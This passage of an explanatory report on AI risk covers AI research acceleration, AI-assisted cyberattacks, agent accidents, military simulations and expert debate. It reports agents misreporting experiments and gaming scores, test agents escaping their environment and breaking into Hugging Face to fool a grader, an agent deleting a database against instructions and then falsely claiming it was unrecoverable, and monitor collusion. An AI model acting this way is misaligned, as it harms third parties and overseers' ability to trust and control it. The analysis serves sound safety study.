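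GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. On a more generous assessment, it achieved 35%, but it made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied older techniques. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

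This is the problem of retrying with an imperfect checker, described earlier, except that here the agents seem to have exploited the checker knowingly. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a research team that relied on such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

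Models struggled with more than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably encountered the human method in training, and neither matched the original paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results.

InnovationEval used only one research problem and compared AI with a published method, which is a high bar. People publish the ideas that worked, usually after dropping others, so a typical human researcher with the same budget might also have failed. Owen and Bye call AI "far from automating AI R&D" but add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

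The result fits METR's November tests, in which models were weaker at research tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. Agents do better when the procedure is already known. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, by itself. Sina's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026) adds that Sol scored 16.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on a combined index of self-improvement skills. Training a smaller model is useful, but it does not require the agent to discover a better training method.

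### Faster research with people in charge

The results look very different when people and AI work together. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Its researchers spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

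METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers reported only "signs of life" that this might change soon.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. An AI model that can't finish a research project alone can still speed up researchers by writing code and running experiments while they choose the direction and reject bad results. As in the earlier case, people do the few steps that the agent does badly, so unreliability is a much weaker barrier to AI progress than to an AI takeover.

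A small pilot trial gives some indication of how quickly this help is improving. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial provides little evidence about the judgement that InnovationEval tested, because it was a pilot and running time is easy to measure.

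Speeding up one task also doesn't necessarily speed up overall progress by the same amount. Research depends on computing power as well as people's time, so making every researcher 1.8 times as fast would probably speed up progress by less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They interpret METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress due to AI, which would be a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity.

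#### How firm is the estimate?

METR's main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). As Bot Mutiny explains, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

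Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. The case for a figure near two depends partly on trusting METR's judgement of data it could not publish. The public evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for any exact figure.

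The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where agents had already improved fastest. If faster research improved agents only at work that a computer can score, they might remain unreliable at the open-ended planning that takeover requires. They might not stay unreliable for long if it also improved their judgement. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

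METR's risk assessments became less reassuring during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One reason was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

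Unreliable agents therefore cannot take over alone, but people may be using them to build more reliable ones. Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval with more research problems, which should help show when that work no longer needs people. The most worrying result would be an agent that matched a human method it had never seen and reported its experiments accurately, because it could then work on its own weaknesses without people choosing its direction or catching its mistakes.

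## Observed attacks, accidents and near misses

Unlike capability tests, recorded incidents provide some evidence of what people choose to do with AI systems and how often things go wrong in ordinary use. In most of the publicly known attacks, people chose the aim and the targets, and AI did much of the remaining work. The main exception is an intrusion in July 2026 that nobody ordered.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

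In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state and banned the attackers' accounts.

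Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in a cyber espionage campaign, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take.

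Claude also overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the attackers had to check the results. But checking a password takes seconds, so these errors slowed the attackers without stopping them.

At the time, even GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of just over two hours. The campaign is therefore an example of skilled people getting a lot of work out of agents that they could not have trusted to run the operation alone. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how many of these targets the group would have breached without AI. Most of the public evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had the clearest view of what its model did but could see little of the attackers' other work.

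### More attacks in autumn 2026

A year later, criminals with fewer resources were using similar methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in. Developers originally built them for organisations to test their own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

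The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks' advantages were speed, low cost and thoroughness. They were also "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be quieter.

Being easy to detect matters less when attackers can use a framework to try many organisations at once, because one organisation catching them does not protect the others. Attackers also profit from victims that have no one watching for attacks. Unreliable agents are good enough for this, because only some of the targets need to be careless.

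The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has issued two warnings about such tools. The November warning, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), concerns a framework called ARTEX that attackers had used since at least August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

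ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and security testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers. The pages that appeared after the removal do show that a developer can do little to withdraw a tool once others have copied it.

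The FBI issued the second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. It describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure around the world, as well as government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. An executive order requires agencies to use the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

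ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs in these attacks, while the frameworks carry out the steps from initial exploration to data theft. The FBI named no victims or culprits and did not say how many attacks there had been. Skinner adds that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that such attacks are happening, but they can't be used to estimate how common or damaging the attacks are.

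Japanese businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about five times as many per day. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, well above the 1,256 cases in the whole previous fiscal year. The count of people affected reached about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because many people appear in several breaches.

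These figures count all breaches, with or without AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the official count does not show how many. Breaches through outside suppliers have also surged, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), and one breach at a supplier can lead many customers to file reports. The number of separate attacks may therefore have grown less than the number of reports. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so it misses some attacks.

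British, American and Japanese evidence all suggests that attacks increased in the same few months, so a change in one country's reporting rules is unlikely to explain the increase. The evidence also fits the prediction that AI-assisted break-ins would remain possible if agents stayed unreliable. But the harm was mostly stolen data and money, and none of these sources describes a lasting failure of a vital service.

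### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

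| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks out an internal software service. The security team investigates and later rebuilds it, which also erases the message board |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents create a new message board |
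| 10–11 July | Agents find Hugging Face login credentials on the internet and break into the company's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents, while others turn to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test on which GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

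#### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting what they already had.

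Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. A few refused, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained full control of a group of computers that OpenAI used for research. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

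#### What people did

This was misalignment by the definitions used here, because the agents used methods that their developer did not want. But OpenAI's choices made it much more likely. The company set its agents a hacking test with many unsolvable tasks, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and left out safeguards that protect its public products. It later found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a few agents may still try to do so if a company launches tens of thousands of them.

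OpenAI also missed several warnings. The staff who dealt with the outage in early July did not know that another team had seen the message board in May. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not these ones. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

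### Are unreliable agents harmless when they act alone?

The incident shows that an agent can be poor at long, open-ended work and still help to break into a well-known technology company. The agents failed at their assigned tasks, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and repeatedly got in one another's way. One group complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain in Epoch AI's test of AI research.

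The message board explains much of this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. When one agent made a discovery, all the others could build on it. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and an agent has a 2% chance of success at each. Alone, it would complete all five about three times in a billion attempts. If 700 agents independently tried every step and shared each success, the group would almost certainly finish.

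Real failures overlap, so the actual advantage is smaller. But sharing changes the earlier argument about chains, because a failure ends only one agent's attempt if the group keeps every success. The agents also made use of failure by persuading others that were low on budget to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

The incident also tests the earlier calculation that a conspiracy of a thousand agents would almost certainly expose itself within a year. These agents were conspicuous. Similar activity had knocked out an internal service on 4 July, and they wrote their plans in messages that anyone with access could have read. OpenAI still took eight days after the breach to notice them. Their mistakes offered little protection because nobody was checking the places where the evidence appeared.

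However, the incident does not show that unreliable agents could take over. The agents involved were trying to get a better test score, and Wijk and colleagues found that those who discussed altering their records were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. Hugging Face could lock them out by withdrawing their access. A group of agents seeking lasting control would have to hide from people searching for it and agree on much more than how to pass a test.

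It is also unclear how far the agents would have gone. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. The attack had therefore lost most of its force before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so defenders deserve only part of the credit for containing it.

The agents in this incident fit the thought experiment fairly well, because it assumes only that agents are unreliable, not that they are weak. Others may read the incident as evidence about strong agents instead. They have a fair case that these agents were not weak, since the internal model was unusually persistent and finding unknown flaws in several systems takes great skill. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*,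 calling the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

The independent investigation has its own limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential information. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether similar incidents had occurred. They had so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had joined the attack, to analyse it. Those copies made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that the model was misleading them about the attack. The basic facts are much more certain than the details of the agents' motives, because both reports agree on those facts and Hugging Face detected the attack independently.

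### Accidents with trusted agents

Agents have also done damage when neither they nor anyone else had a harmful aim. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin described how a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers depend on.

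The agent's false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten what was left. People who rely on an agent to run a system may also rely on it to explain what went wrong, so its errors can compound.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Engineers had let it make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to an employee whose access was too broad, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

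Both explanations can be true. The agent made a bad choice, and the company had given it enough access for that choice to matter. OpenAI's outage on 4 July was similar. The agents' activity was misaligned, but the outage was an accident because they overloaded a service that they were using themselves.

These accidents remained small because people could restore what the agents had broken. A database may have a backup, which is no help with physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer. The cases are good evidence that agents sometimes take drastic, unrequested steps with whatever access they have. Because the damage was reversible, they are poor evidence of how severe an accident would be in a power grid or a hospital. Severity depends mainly on how much authority people give the agents and whether they can undo the result.

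### Simulated military crises

No language model is known to have caused a military catastrophe, so researchers have studied the risk in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

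Newer models have not clearly been more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though some reduced the level of violence.

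It is hard to tell whether these results are unusually aggressive without comparing them to how people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison by giving an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions. Such a model could therefore badly mislead a commander who used it to predict how a particular opponent would behave.

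The simulations could overstate or understate the risk of escalation in a real crisis. A model may recognise the situation as a game and treat nuclear weapons as just another move, and a scenario written around a confrontation encourages escalation. Real governments also have advisers, allies and officers who can refuse an order. But a real crisis would bring false reports, broken communications and more time pressure than these models faced. The percentages are not estimates of how likely a war would be if governments used AI.

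As in other accidents, a single error could be enough to cause a disaster if a leader under pressure accepted a bad recommendation. The danger comes more from people who trust an agent's advice or let it act before anyone has checked its work than from the agent's ability to fight a war.

### What incident records miss

Investigators often have to infer that an attacker used AI. The signs the FBI lists include very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found credentials. Some conventional automated attacks may show the same signs, while an agent that works slowly may look like a person. Fast, clumsy attacks are therefore probably overrepresented among those that officials identify as AI-assisted. The NCSC's finding that such attacks are noisy may partly reflect this, because it could only describe attacks that someone had noticed.

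The first accounts of an attack can also be badly wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents were responsible. Officials' knowledge lags behind events too. On 3 November, British officials were warning about the growing number of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's earlier report, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said attacks had been rising since September.

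Organisations also have reasons to hide or publicise incidents. A company that admits a breach may lose customers, and one that blames AI may look less careless than one that blames an unpatched server. An AI developer that reports misuse shows that its monitoring works, but also that its safeguards failed. As with influence operations, developers' reports miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Records of accidents may be the least complete, because a company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to tell anyone.

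The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If 1,000 independent incidents had occurred without one, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as one in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Real incidents also aren't independent and don't carry a fixed risk, because models, defences and attackers keep changing.

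Most recorded attackers wanted money or information, so they had reasons to leave their victims' systems working. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what someone seeking mass destruction would attempt with the same tools.

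## What experts argue and forecast about misuse, misalignment and accidents

Tests and incident records provide little evidence about the most extreme outcomes, so estimates of them depend on judgement. Experts who accept much of the same evidence still disagree about what to fear most. Some worry about people misusing AI, others about AI systems with unwanted aims, and others about institutions relying on systems they can't control. Nearly all of them were considering increasingly capable agents, and some of their arguments are weaker if agents stay unreliable.

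### Common skills and rare intentions

The general case for fearing misuse predates today's AI models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example was a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. No government can watch everybody, and among billions of people a few would use such a weapon whatever the consequences.

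AI could make such a world more likely by spreading skills that are now rare. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would kill on a huge scale if they could. If only one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to intent, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI help raised the share of capable people to one in 100, the expected number would be eight. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could create a danger without acting alone, by supplying skill to a person who provides the intent, patience and judgement.

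Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how human decisions about very advanced AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Martin rated groups of scenarios by plausibility and severity, and describes the scores as initial intuitions, not rigorous analysis.

| Scenarios | Plausibility | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
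| War | Moderate | High | An automated warning system miscalculates and sets off a nuclear exchange |
| Totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | A regime uses AI surveillance and persuasion to make its rule permanent |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | Connected AI systems fail together and take banks and hospitals with them |

The report summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* ranks war as the largest threat, partly because new technologies have often made wars more destructive. It identifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as near-term dangers because they depend more on software and knowledge than on hardware. The summary adds that many of the most dangerous abilities may arrive before fully transformative AI, which makes its concerns about weapons more relevant to a world of unreliable agents than its title suggests.

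Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, similarly worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another.

Critics reply that an attacker needs more than skill. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, points out that chemical, biological and nuclear attacks are very rare, although cyberattacks are common. Anyone planning one of the rarer attacks has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without being caught. The researcher thinks information matters most for biological weapons, and wants to use the time gained from model safeguards to build physical defences such as early detection of outbreaks.

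The essay's author expects AI to help defenders more than hackers in the long run. Software companies neglect security partly because programmers who fix flaws aren't building new features, and cheap AI coding would remove that trade-off. Agents could also serve as a small hospital's round-the-clock security staff, installing updates and watching for intruders.

The hopeful view of cybersecurity depends on reliable agents. A hospital needs its security agent to work nearly every time, while an attacker's agent can fail at most hospitals and still be worth running. If agents stay unreliable, this therefore weakens the hopeful view more than the fearful one. The weak results of AI-written patches also support this conclusion.

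Defences that don't rely on agents are less affected if agents stay unreliable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model can't be the main protection, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have, such as whether a user who requests a persuasive email is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would rely more on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems, staff training and screening orders for biological materials.

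In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls worked, at great cost, because weapons require enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI and expect rival states to match the leading models within months. They also concede to those who fear misuse that attackers can use a new technology without reorganising, whereas companies take years to reorganise around it, which delays its economic effects.

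### Misalignment without a master plan

Agents that often fail could hardly carry out the long, concealed plan in Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover. But a misaligned agent can do harm without such a plan. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of restarting their tests, and they were only trying to get a better score. An agent with access to something more dangerous than a test could cause serious damage in the same time.

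The protection could also disappear quickly, as the earlier 500-step example showed. After watching agents fail for years, a company might give misaligned ones broad access because they seem too unreliable to be dangerous. A modest improvement in reliability would then make them dangerous before anyone reconsidered that access.

Misaligned agents might also affect their successors if they help train them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously during this process, and its author doubts it would stay exactly constant. If each generation were 10% more misaligned than the one before, the tenth successor would be 2.6 times as misaligned as the original; if each were 10% less misaligned, the tenth would be about a third as misaligned. The author thinks developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort, but is not certain.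 If agents stay unreliable, people remain in charge of the research and have a chance to correct each generation, provided they look for the problem.

The same essay makes a good argument against fearing that AI models are secretly plotting. Its author thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are still related to the assigned task. A model may cheat or ignore obvious limits to finish a task, but it doesn't pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, developers could use one AI model to monitor another without worrying that the two would conspire.

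The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI connected to its own agents a week after the essay appeared, supports part of this argument, because the agents' aims stayed tied to the test. However, hundreds of agents with separate tasks cooperated in an attack that many recognised as wrong. They all had an interest in fooling the same grader, which a monitor would not normally share. But a monitor that developers also train and score might acquire a similar interest, so bounded misalignment doesn't completely rule out collusion.

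Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that more research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

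They also argue that an AI system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them "as quickly as possible" would never be put in charge of a factory. This argument should be especially strong if agents stay unreliable, because unreliable agents would often fail these early trials.

But OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. This concession is important because both are prominent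 sceptics and uneven ability is half of the premise examined here.

They have not changed their minds about the remedy. They see the incidents mainly as security failures, and think extra money would achieve more if spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They are also encouraged that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Agents that stayed unreliable would presumably stay bad at hiding, though this helps only if someone is monitoring them.

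In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) link misalignment more directly to unreliability, arguing that apparent rebellions are signs of how limited language models are. In their view, a truly general intelligence would stop and question a plan when events made it look absurd, but language models can't do this, so they carry on with whatever story they are in.

If that is right, such incidents should continue while agents stay unreliable and become less common as agents improve. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face saw that it was wrong and went ahead anyway, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. People also do terrible things after thinking carefully about their aims, so an agent that learned to question its plans wouldn't necessarily choose better ones.

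### When a person only has to give the order

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that people will misuse agents mainly by telling them to go and do something, and that what happens after that first instruction may look the same as if the agent had chosen the aim itself.

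The technical defences overlap too. Developers have to find inputs that would make a model behave very differently, both to check whether it is hiding its real aims and whether an attacker has planted a secret trigger. Ngo would therefore group people and AI systems together as "misaligned coalitions" whenever they try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

Ngo thinks the size of the coalition matters more than its leader. Publishing powerful open models looks reckless if the worry is that terrorists will make biological weapons, but if the worry is a government that has its own models anyway, open models might help everyone else defend themselves.

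Ngo's argument works best for agents that can finish a task on their own. If they can't, the person who gives the order has to stay to check results, restart failed attempts and do the steps that the agents do badly. A coalition led by skilled people can then do things that the same agents could not do alone, so who is in charge matters a great deal. People are also easier to deter than software. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who is willing to risk a refusal from an American model, but not the discovery of the whole plan.

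The two categories still overlap for short or repetitive tasks. Someone who starts a self-spreading program and leaves it running has misused AI, but defenders then face a program acting on its own.

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes the terms for a different reason. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. “Accident” makes this obvious danger sound unpredictable and “misuse” suggests that someone meant harm, so neither word describes a company that cuts corners because its competitors do.

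Such differences in wording can create disagreements that have little to do with facts. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment as misuse, while the harm it causes would usually count as an accident under the definitions used here. So two people could expect the same events and disagree about whether misuse is the main danger. "Loss of control" has a similar problem. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, found that even writers who discuss it at length often don't first explain what control is.

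### Accidents and the institutions behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary incentives to prevent most serious accidents. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think countries will also be careful with civilian AI because most of the harm from accidents would fall within their own borders, and they point out that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not lead to an arms race.

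Unreliable agents should strengthen these incentives, because a careless company would suffer frequent failures and learn from them. The incentives are weaker where failures are rare or victims can't tell who caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of harm that is hard to trace, since researchers still disagree about how much its algorithms have done. They also worry about a company so large that its mistakes could take down everyone else, such as one whose agent controlled almost every consumer device.

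Their analysis explicitly excludes military AI. This is a large gap, since war is what most worries Samuel Martin, and rivals who fear losing a war may accept risks that no airline would. The argument that institutions will manage accidents is therefore much more convincing for civilian products than for weapons.

Samuel Martin also describes a future in which AI products are unreliable but so cheap that companies put them everywhere. The products make errors in medicine, social work and diplomacy, and officials who depend on them gradually lose the ability to manage without them. In another of these scenarios, a computer virus spreads through connected AI systems, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Recovery is slow because experts have to replace the damaged systems.

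These are among the few published scenarios in which AI's unreliability is a cause of disaster. Samuel Martin rates this group as the most plausible but the least severe, because no single failure leads clearly to an existential catastrophe. But this report's definition of catastrophe also covers less severe outcomes, such as a lasting collapse of banking or health care.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without an AI malfunction or a malicious actor. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI gradually replaced that contribution, institutions would have less reason to respond to human needs, and people might lose the power to change course. The argument depends on AI doing most of what people now do. If agents were unreliable, institutions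 would still need many workers and officials, so the process would probably stall before it became irreversible.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that if things go badly, no single cause will be to blame. The essay calls this outcome a "hot mess", but uses the phrase differently from the study of scattered errors described earlier. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict the best models, and secrecy feeds an arms race with China. The essay compares this to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved intended.

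Most of these steps could happen with unreliable agents. In the last one, a country strikes first because its leaders believe AI and robots have given it a temporary advantage, and the belief doesn't have to be true. The idea is hard to test, though, because almost any disaster would seem to confirm it.

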